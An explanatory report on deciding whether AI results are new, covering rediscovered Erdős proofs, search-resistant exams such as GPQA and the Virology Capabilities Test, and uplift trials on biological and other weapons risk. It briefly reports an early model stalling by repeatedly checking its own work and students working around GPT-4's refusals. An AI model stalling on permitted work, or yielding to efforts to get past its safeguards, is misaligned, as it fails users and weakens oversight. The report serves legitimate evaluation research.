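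Weil's words described everything mathematicians have ever published, rather than the database that Sellke's described. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, it published remarks from outside mathematicians with the result. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that Bloom was one of them.

### The value of finding a lost solution

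GPT-5's searches were useful even though other people had found the solutions. Sawhney and Sellke say that mathematicians had wasted much effort on problems that were already solved. François Charton, an AI engineer quoted by Physics World, says that language models "have proven their worth at literature search". Swanson had done something similar for migraine when he drew attention to the forgotten reports on magnesium.

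An evaluator who gave credit only for unpublished answers would have given GPT-5 a zero on all ten problems. Yet Bloom, a specialist who runs the site, hadn't known about the published solutions.

It's harder to say how much GPT-5 helped, because there was no comparison group of mathematicians using only a search engine. Sawhney's account suggests that an expert would have found some of the papers anyway, given time. A beginner might not have recognised the right paper, since old proofs don't always mention Erdős or use his wording.

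### The public record of AI contributions

The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki page to record what AI had contributed to each Erdős problem, and other people helped to maintain it. The page is no longer updated, and its latest data are from June 30, 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, counted the problems in each category.

| Category | What it means | Problems |
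|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Little human help, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI alongside literature | Little human help, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI building on literature | Little human help, comparable earlier work known beforehand | 37 |
| Human-AI collaboration | Significant human help, with or without earlier work | 116 |
| Literature search | AI looked for earlier or related work | 77 |
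| Formalization | AI helped to write a result in a language that a computer can check | 184 |

Two small categories cover rewriting (9 problems) and computation (3).

A solution moves from "AI standalone" to "AI alongside literature" when someone finds an old paper with a comparable result. The wiki had 61 entries under "AI standalone" and 25 under "AI alongside literature", some of them about the same problem. In all 86 entries, an AI had worked with little help and nobody knew of comparable work beforehand. Such work was later found for 29% of them.

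That share could still rise, because further searches may uncover more old papers. It also isn't a general rate because, as *From Solvers to Research* points out, the wiki doesn't list every attempt, and its entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results. And "comparable" work isn't necessarily identical.

The site has newer totals, but they don't separate new proofs from rediscovered ones, because a problem's status changes to "solved" in both cases. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which tracks the site's database, counted 576 resolved and 645 unresolved problems on October 17, 2026.

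### Two proofs that already existed

In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price were giving batches of Erdős problems to language models. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that early on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which is about sums of sets of whole numbers. He wrote that, to their knowledge, it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem on its own before any person had.

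A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto, who said he had now made this mistake twice, asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully. Both the people who listed the problem and the people who solved it again had missed the paper, even though Erdős was the most obvious author to check.

The earlier source for problem 397 was less obvious. The problem concerns the numbers C(2m, m), which count the ways to choose m things out of 2m. For example, C(4, 2) is 6. Erdős's question was whether there are only finitely many cases in which two products of such numbers are equal, if all the numbers are different. There are infinitely many. For any whole number a of at least 2, with c = 8a² + 8a + 1:

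C(2a, a) × C(4a + 4, 2a + 2) × C(2c, c) = C(2a + 2, a + 1) × C(4a, 2a) × C(2c + 2, c + 1)

When a is 2, c is 49. The first two numbers on the left multiply to 6 × 924 = 5,544, which is 3.96 times the product of the first two on the right, 20 × 70 = 1,400. The last number on the right, C(100, 50), is also exactly 3.96 times the last on the left, C(98, 49), so the two sides are equal.

Anyone who knows some algebra can confirm the general formula in a few minutes, but doing so doesn't show whether somebody had already answered the question. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems in January 2026, including problem 397. That problem turned out to be from a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A search of only English-language research journals would have been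 unlikely to find it.

### A search that found nothing

On January 4, 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. KoishiChan, a forum member who had often found earlier proofs of problems that AI had apparently solved, looked for one here but found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an account of the proof, acknowledges that an earlier proof may still exist. Tao called the solution a milestone, but added that people had already proved similar results in similar ways. He also noted that people had later found published solutions to most of the problems AI had solved before.

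KoishiChan's failure to find a published proof is better evidence than most unsuccessful searches, because KoishiChan has a record of finding such proofs. Even the best machine patent examiner missed about half of the documents that human examiners had cited.

Experts working for a large company can also have trouble telling whether an answer is new. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems marked as open. Its Gemini model picked out promising answers, and human experts then judged whether they were correct and new. The team settled 13 of the 700. *From Solvers to Research* divides these into five apparently new solutions and eight that were already in the literature, while Quanta Magazine gives four and nine. Someone may have found an earlier proof of one of the five between the two counts.

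### When two results are the same

Finding an old paper doesn't always show that an answer was already published, because someone has to decide whether the paper contains the same result. Gemini found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper had solved problem 1089, apparently without its authors realising. A reader would need to understand both the remark and the problem to see that the remark solved it.

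The problem may also be ambiguous. Problem 741 depends on the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set. Mathematicians define density in several ways. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe how an AI agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version is still open. If an old paper had dealt with only one version, people could reasonably disagree about whether the problem had already been solved.

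Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum between copying and discovery. At one end, a model repeats a proof from its training data. Further along, it recombines known results and techniques, which can be legitimate research. They warn that even a famous problem might be solved by a small change to existing methods that everybody had missed, and that experts may need time to distinguish a significant new idea from repackaged work. Anyone applying California's phrase "substantially similar form" would have to make the same judgement, usually about statements much less precise than a theorem.

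An AI's answer is easier to confirm as new when the problem is famous. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and forgotten, but that others, including the unit distance conjecture, had been the subject of numerous papers. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody had to search old Chinese exam papers for an earlier proof, because mathematicians everywhere would have heard of one. When one person asks a chatbot a narrow technical question, few people would know whether the answer had already been published.

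### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. According to *From Solvers to Research*, 719 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, remained after OpenAI withdrew three.

The three withdrawals were due to a sign error that the manuscripts shared, not to earlier publication. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted another 14 that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics. They also found that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Lean can verify a proof, but it doesn't check whether someone else had already proved the same theorem.

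Checking whether these results were already published takes much more human work. Even at one working day of literature searching per group, the 372 groups would take one expert about a year and a half. The Erdős site had volunteers who already knew its problems, but OpenAI's results cover most areas of mathematics, and checking them requires specialists in each.

OpenAI also gave checkers little information about how the model had reached its answers. Leech and colleagues report that the company published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, a reader who found an old proof would struggle to tell whether the model had used it or arrived at the same idea independently. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI set out a procedure for revisions and citations and promised to improve the citations in future releases.

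### Google's AI co-scientist

A dispute in biology was harder to settle because the earlier paper contained only part of the answer. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that proposes research hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, and hadn't yet published their main conclusion. They asked the system the same question, and two days later its top hypothesis matched theirs. Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that Google replied it didn't.

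New Scientist then reported that the team had published a key part of the hypothesis in 2023, and that the system had received that paper as input. The paper described how the elements spread. The unpublished discovery was that this process was less limited than the researchers had thought at the time. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces, which the system had put together.

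Both descriptions can be right. Nobody had published the whole hypothesis, so Google and Penadés could say that the system hadn't copied it. Critics could say that the system had started with most of the answer. The facts it started with were scattered, so the patent test of novelty would probably count the hypothesis as new.

Whether it was obvious is harder to judge. The researchers wrote the 2023 paper themselves and still didn't see at first how far the process extended, which suggests the last step was difficult. But New Scientist suggested the system might simply have overlooked the limit that had held the researchers back. The team also knew the answer when it wrote the question, so it could point the system at the right problem, as a patent examiner can with hindsight.

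News reports compared the system's two days with the team's years of work, but the team had spent much of that time on experiments. The system ran no experiments, and without the team's results nobody would have known that its top hypothesis was correct.

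## Exam questions that a web search does not answer

With the Erdős problems, people looked for an earlier solution after a model had produced one. Some evaluators arrange the search before they test a model. They write exam questions, ask people without the right training to look for the answers online, and keep the questions those people get wrong. A model that answers the remaining questions has done something those people couldn't do with a search engine.

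### GPQA's web-access check

The best-known exam of this kind is GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", which Rein and colleagues published in 2023. It has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The question writers had a PhD in the subject or were working towards one. Other experts in the same subject then tried each question, as did three "non-experts", highly skilled people from other fields. The non-experts could use any website but no AI assistants, and spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question.

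The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and the non-experts 34%. Guessing at random would give 25%. If the non-experts guessed whenever they failed to find an answer, they found the answers to only about 12% of the questions.

AI companies mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. This selection is less strict than it sounds, because only three non-experts tried each question. A question that half of all such non-experts could answer still had a 50% chance of being missed by most of the three.

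GPQA Diamond is now too easy for the best models. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026), which covers the abilities and safety of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, gives Mythos 5 a score of 94.1%. Anthropic plans to stop reporting results on the exam.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Unlike GPQA, which covers academic science, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory problems. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio released it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team produced the questions.

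1. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience. The average was nearly six years.
2. The virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. SecureBio counts 68 contributors, while AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* mentions 57.
3. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, without knowing who had written it.
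4. Non-experts tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed those they could answer.

This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. The team excluded some material that it judged too hazardous. The team also says that the exam doesn't measure danger directly, because researchers use all of the techniques every day for beneficial work.

To get a human score, SecureBio asked virologists which methods they knew best and gave each of them questions on those methods. The experts averaged only 22.1%, even though they could use the internet (Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 2025).

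The scoring partly explains that low figure. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. An expert who judged each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get credit on only 21% of such questions. So virologists could score 22.1% and still give good advice about their own methods much more often than that.

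OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio suggests that models predict this agreement well because they have learned from many specialists' writing. An individual virologist has only their own experience and what they can look up.

These scores compare an expert who has the internet with a model working alone. They cover two of the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, leaving out people working with the model. They can't show how much a model would help a beginner. Measuring that takes a trial in which novices attempt such questions with and without a model.

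### Scores in 2026

In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert who had taken the exam. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the same result for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two scores for Astra because it refused some questions. Astra scored 55.8%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raises that to 63.1%, the most it could have scored if it had answered every question.

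| Who took the test | Who reported the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own fields | SecureBio | 22.1% |
| o3 (2025) | SecureBio | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Anthropic | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | SecureBio | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | 55.8% |

Anthropic has tested two more models since June. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a score of 59%, three points above Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, using updated testing software. With the same update, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%, reversing their order, so differences of a few points between models mean very little.

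Scores have barely moved since the spring, and it's unclear why. The remaining questions may be very hard, or the models may be refusing some of them. Some official answers may also be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models' answers consistently differed from the answer key.

### What is left to measure above the expert baseline

Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable once it reaches the experts' average. OpenAI's threshold is 31%, roughly the level that the best fifth of the experts reached. Every model in the table passes both thresholds, so the companies learn almost nothing when a new model passes them.

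A harder exam helps only for a while. SecureBio wrote one called World-Class Biology, with 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, again higher than any human expert. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai says that tests beyond expert level will need new tools. He also points out that the VCT covers only one question and one answer at a time, whereas someone with a failing experiment would keep asking questions.

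Short questions can also miss large differences between models. Anthropic found that Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on its automated biology tests. It then gave both models 24 hours to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work, so it delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second. Three runs are too few to measure the difference.

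Experts can also rate a model's answers. Those who probe Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities use a scale of 0 to 4 to rate how much the model helped them, where 0 means "No useful information beyond textbooks/simple web search". The scale includes a comparison with public sources, but each expert has to imagine what a search would have found. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

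OpenAI has started asking models to predict the results of unpublished experiments. In one test, OpenAI gives the model measurements for about half of 411 variants of a well-studied human protein and asks it to predict the rest. As far as anyone knows, the answers are not in public text. OpenAI also kept the best-studied variants out of the set to be predicted, because published papers might reveal their measurements. A perfect score is 1, OpenAI's provisional threshold is 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40.

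### Epoch AI's criticism of biology exams

In an article published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. They found that most of the common public exams were weak evidence about what a model would let an amateur do.

One of these exams, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has more than 1,200 multiple-choice questions on biology. Ho and Berg thought many of them were like science quiz questions, perhaps because the exam was designed for research on making models forget hazardous facts. In another, ProtocolQA, the model has to say how to fix errors that were added to published laboratory protocols. It's unclear how closely these errors resemble the ones people actually make. A person in a laboratory could also download the correct protocol, so a model that spots the error may be no more useful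 than the original web page.

Models had also neared perfect scores on most of these exams within about two years. Ho and Berg argued that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because exams leave out so much of real laboratory work. They considered the VCT much more informative than the other two. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards in 2025, since the results made the risk harder to rule out.

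The trend towards perfect scores partly reflected the multiple-choice format. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the ProtocolQA questions so that the model has to write its own answer. In September 2026 Astra, one of the most capable models available, scored 41.4% on them, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. Both scores are below OpenAI's expert threshold of 54%. The objection that the correct protocols are public still applies, whether a model passes or fails.

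### Whether the answers are written down

Defenders of troubleshooting exams reply that the exams test knowledge that is rarely written down. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes some of this knowledge as received wisdom, such as the steps people leave out when they write up a protocol. SecureBio says that virologists pick it up in lab meetings and hallway conversations. Someone whose experiment has failed may have the correct public protocol and still need a colleague to explain the problem.

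Taken literally, though, this reply makes the models' scores hard to explain, because language models learn mostly from text. If nobody had written the knowledge down, a model would have to work it out from general principles. SecureBio's explanation is that models have combined pieces scattered across papers, online forums and patents. If so, the knowledge was already public, in the same sense as Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, and only seemed unwritten because no single person had read all the pieces. This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't prove it. Checking it would require finding the pieces in the training data, which the companies keep secret.

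OpenAI tried to rule out public sources when it made TroubleshootingBench. It asked scientists to write out 52 protocols that they had used and that were not available online. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to substantially change at least several steps. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, describing a mistake and the failed result. Astra scored 48.4%, above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%, and the company is considering retiring the test. An unpublished protocol can still fail for a reason that textbooks explain, so public text may contain the answers to some of the questions.

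Some laboratory skills, such as hand movements learned through practice, can't be put into words. Ho and Berg note that written exams generally don't test these skills.

### Why a failed search doesn't show that an answer is unpublished

Suppose an evaluator asks which of 40 solvents removes varnish V without harming pigment P. As before, one web page says that solvent S dissolves V and another says that S leaves P unharmed. A tester who doesn't know the field goes through the solvents in random order, taking three minutes to check each one. In half an hour the tester can check ten and has a 25% chance of reaching S. Three out of four testers would fail, and the question would probably count as search-resistant. With two hours, every tester could check all 40 and find the answer.

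When an answer requires combining two public pages and testers fail to find it, the evaluator has measured how hard it is for that kind of person to find and combine the pages in the time allowed. The evaluator would see the same result if the answer were in a single thesis that the testers didn't know how to look for, if they found the right page but didn't understand it, or if nobody had ever published the answer.

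Search resistance is therefore a poor test of whether information is public under a law such as California's SB 53. A developer could point to the two web pages, or to the thesis, no matter how many testers had missed them. Search resistance is a better guide to whether a model might help someone, because it reflects the work of finding and combining scattered facts. Text-matching scores don't measure that work, and it can count as routine under the patent test of obviousness.

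The result also depends on who attempts the questions and how much time they have. GPQA's non-experts were highly skilled in other sciences, so most people would probably have found even fewer answers. A virologist who is short of time could fail a question that a patient amateur would eventually answer.

### How search resistance ages

GPQA's non-experts could not use AI assistants, a rule that was easy to follow in 2023. Google began showing AI-written answers above its ordinary search results in 2024, and people can now ask a chatbot to search for them. Someone who repeated the check with today's default tools might get a model's answer without meaning to. Since a model can get 94% of the Diamond questions right, many of those questions would probably no longer count as "Google-proof", even if no relevant web page had changed.

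Letting testers use AI answers in web searches causes the same problem as giving patent law's skilled person a chatbot. If the evaluator blocks those answers, the testers have fewer tools than an ordinary person with a phone, so the comparison is a less accurate measure of what a new model changes in practice.

The questions and answers can also leak onto the web, as they have for other AI tests. According to the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic uses a blocklist when it runs Humanity's Last Exam, another set of very hard questions, presumably to keep models away from pages that give the answers. A virologist who has never seen the exam can also make an answer easy to find by explaining a common mistake in a blog post.

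## Trials that compare people with a model to people with only the internet

To measure how much a model helps the people who use it, researchers give some volunteers a model and compare their results with those of volunteers who have only the internet. This is the most direct way to measure uplift, which exams can't show, but it is slow and expensive. The result also depends on what the researchers let the comparison group use.

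### How a trial works

1. Researchers assign participants at random to two groups, called arms. With enough people, chance spreads skill and motivation fairly evenly between them.
2. The control arm attempts a task using the internet.
3. The treatment arm attempts the same task using the internet and a model.
4. Graders score the results without knowing which arm produced them, so their opinion of AI can't affect the scores.

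Participants always know whether they have a model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such trials, and warn in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that participants' expectations can therefore affect the outcome. Someone who believes a chatbot will help may try harder, or may stop checking their own work.

Researchers often report the result as a risk ratio, the share of the treatment arm that succeeds divided by the share of the control arm that does. The term comes from medicine, and "risk" here means the chance of success. If 20 of 100 people succeed with a model and 10 of 100 succeed without one, the risk ratio is 2. The uplift ratio of Vaccaro and colleagues is the same calculation.

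A small trial can produce a ratio of 2 by luck, so researchers also report a 95% confidence interval. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio. In this example, with 200 people, the interval runs from about 0.99 to 4.1. It includes 1, the ratio at which the model makes no difference, so the doubling is not quite statistically significant.

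### The first trials, in 2024

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published one of the first comparisons in January 2024. It had 15 teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. However, a trial with 15 teams could reliably detect only a very large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

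OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) later that month. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course, and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Everyone did five written research tasks, which took about 20 to 30 minutes each. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students.

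Neither increase was statistically significant, but that result depended on how OpenAI analyzed the data. A study that runs many tests will usually find something by chance, so OpenAI set a stricter threshold for significance. In a footnote, it says that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. OpenAI also argues that the usual thresholds are a poor fit for this subject because they are designed to avoid false alarms, and missing a real danger could be much worse.

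The experts seem to have gained more than the students, but OpenAI also gave them a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

The graders also scored originality, partly to see whether GPT-4 helped people combine information in new ways. They found no sign of this, and scores were low in both groups, possibly because participants preferred methods they knew worked. Participants found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected. When a search engine already gives people most of what a task requires, a model can do little to improve their scores.

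### Novices and exam questions

Models had improved a great deal by 2025, when the data company Scale AI and SecureBio ran their study. Zhang, Knight and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer). They gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices in the treatment condition could use several models at once, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

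Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is well above 1, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rather than accuracy itself. The reported accuracies were about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so novices with models were roughly three and a half times as accurate, which is still a large effect.

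The assignment was less strict than in a standard trial. Ten participants without a science background did most of the exam-style questions, alternating between having a model and not having one. The researchers could therefore compare each person's performance with and without a model, but ten people is a small sample of novices. The other 47, who had a science background and could program, each worked in one condition, usually on a single long task.

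On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them. Expert virologists with the internet had scored 22.2%. But models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology exam, a model alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices apparently discarded correct answers or asked for help in the wrong way. More than 80% tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

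Novices with models scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. That result is harder to trust because a few participants found exam questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early.

Only one of the eight sets of tasks showed no uplift. On this long design problem, novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage because participants only had to interpret the right source, not find it. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from models helping novices find information. The evidence is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, and some models refused to help with it.

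### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Someone who can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do it. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, published reflections by one of the leaders of a trial that tested this. The model o3 had outscored most virologists on an exam, and the trial's leaders wanted to know whether that meant a beginner could use it to succeed in a laboratory.

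*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial for which the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects, so not all were new to the science. After four hours of training in how to use language models, 77 participants got the internet and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 76 got only the internet. The models' filters for dangerous requests were switched off.

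The participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks, each with a goal but no instructions. They chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, then did the hands-on work. Staff who didn't know which arm a sample came from tested whether it met the standard.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

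The people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was significant. The closest to significance was on a task that 68.8% completed with models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But this was one of several comparisons, and leaving out people who dropped out can bias the result.

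Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. (Its upper end matches the earlier confidence interval's by coincidence.) By this estimate, there is an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

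The people with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of people reached the step in the model arm than in the internet-only arm. This could matter outside the trial, where someone close to success can keep trying past the eight-week limit.

On the one task with enough successes to analyse, heavy users of the models did no better than light users. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

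### Wrong advice from the models

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can't learn from text. Another is that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, found this when they went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026).

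One task began with choosing materials. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested some, and the original analysis recorded 56 of these as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones, but the original counts made it look as though 44 people had failed at the hands-on work.

| People with models | Number |
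|---|---|
| Took part in the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable procedure | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

If only 29 people had a chance of success, up to 41% of those who reached the hands-on work with a workable plan completed it, instead of 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may explain part of the low uplift. Choosing the materials required no manual skill, and a model with the right information could have worked out which ones to use.

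The 41% is a maximum for the whole group, because people who chose badly might also have been worse at the hands-on work. Even so, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so bad advice was not the only obstacle. These counts cover only the people with models. Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested the right materials at similar rates, but they used the looser standard that Rodriguez and colleagues criticise.

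The reanalysis shows that uplift depends on whether a model's advice is correct, which text-matching scores don't measure. In a trial, a wrong answer wastes the user's time and materials and lowers the success rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible wrong answers could hinder a malicious person more than a refusal would, since someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials could find more uplift. This is reasonable, but even with better advice on choosing materials, people would still have to do the hands-on work themselves.

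### Trials published since February 2026

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon ran the largest newer trial with Nemesys Insights, a consultancy, and published it in July. In the trial, 527 people with limited training wrote plans for hypothetical attacks in one of four fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. One group used a search engine, another used an unreleased model, and a third used a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used a model.

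Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if at least one of the experts' ratings rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of its scale, both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and reports that the new version no longer met it.

The experts also judged whether the scientific instruction in the model-assisted plans was as good as an expert teacher's. Depending on the field, 19% to 69% of the plans met that standard. Yet in three of the four fields, the model produced no material uplift over a search engine. An evaluator who looked only at the quality of the answers would have raised concerns about all four fields.

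In the revision part of the trial, nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having another day to work. The extra day could not have produced the radiological result by itself, because Gupta and colleagues required an improvement in both comparisons.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared the company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. The trial had no internet-only group. Twenty people without a science education had five hours to write a laboratory plan, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person who scored 56 accounted for most of the Kimi K3 average.

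This trial tests whether Beam is more dangerous than a model that anyone can already download. That is a legitimate question about marginal risk, but the trial doesn't measure how much either model helps people beyond what they could find on the internet. Reflection AI nevertheless concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The scores of zero lend this some support, because a model can't have helped much if its users made no progress. But ten people per model are too few to be confident. If one person in ten scores above zero, the true share who would do so could still be more than 40%.

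### Novices and experts

Most trials recruit novices because there are many of them and because companies worry that a model could replace years of training. Experts need less help to become dangerous, and they may be better at using a model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited Anthropic with the only such trial among seven AI companies. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable and say it contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

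In April 2026, Anthropic reported two further trials for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, plans written by biologists with PhDs scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was significant, though even the best plans had flaws. A model can therefore help experts write much better plans. The trial doesn't show whether experts gain more than novices do, which would require giving both groups the same task and the same model.

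Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is about expert teams working on novel weapons, and there is even less evidence about such teams. MCNAIR reviewed how Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 against that threshold and encouraged the company to run larger evaluations with people.

### What the control group could use

When researchers write the rules for a control arm, they are deciding what counts as public. The table compares the rules in five trials.

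| Trial | What the comparison group could use | What was off limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Websites, databases and what they already knew | Chatbots and AI features in search engines |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary web search and other sources | Language models, including AI answers in search results |
| Hong and colleagues | Search engines, textbooks, databases, videos and old forum posts | AI tools, email, messaging and posting on forums |
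| Gupta and colleagues | The internet, through a traditional search engine | The model on trial |
| Reflection AI | Another open-weight model | The internet |

Active Site's rules were the most detailed. Participants could read forums such as Reddit but couldn't post, comment or vote, so only existing answers counted as public. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what people can do without help. But people commonly ask strangers for help online, and a good reply can help in much the same way as a chatbot's, so the rule gives the control group less help than a real person with a web browser could get. Someone planning an attack might avoid asking, though, for fear of drawing attention.

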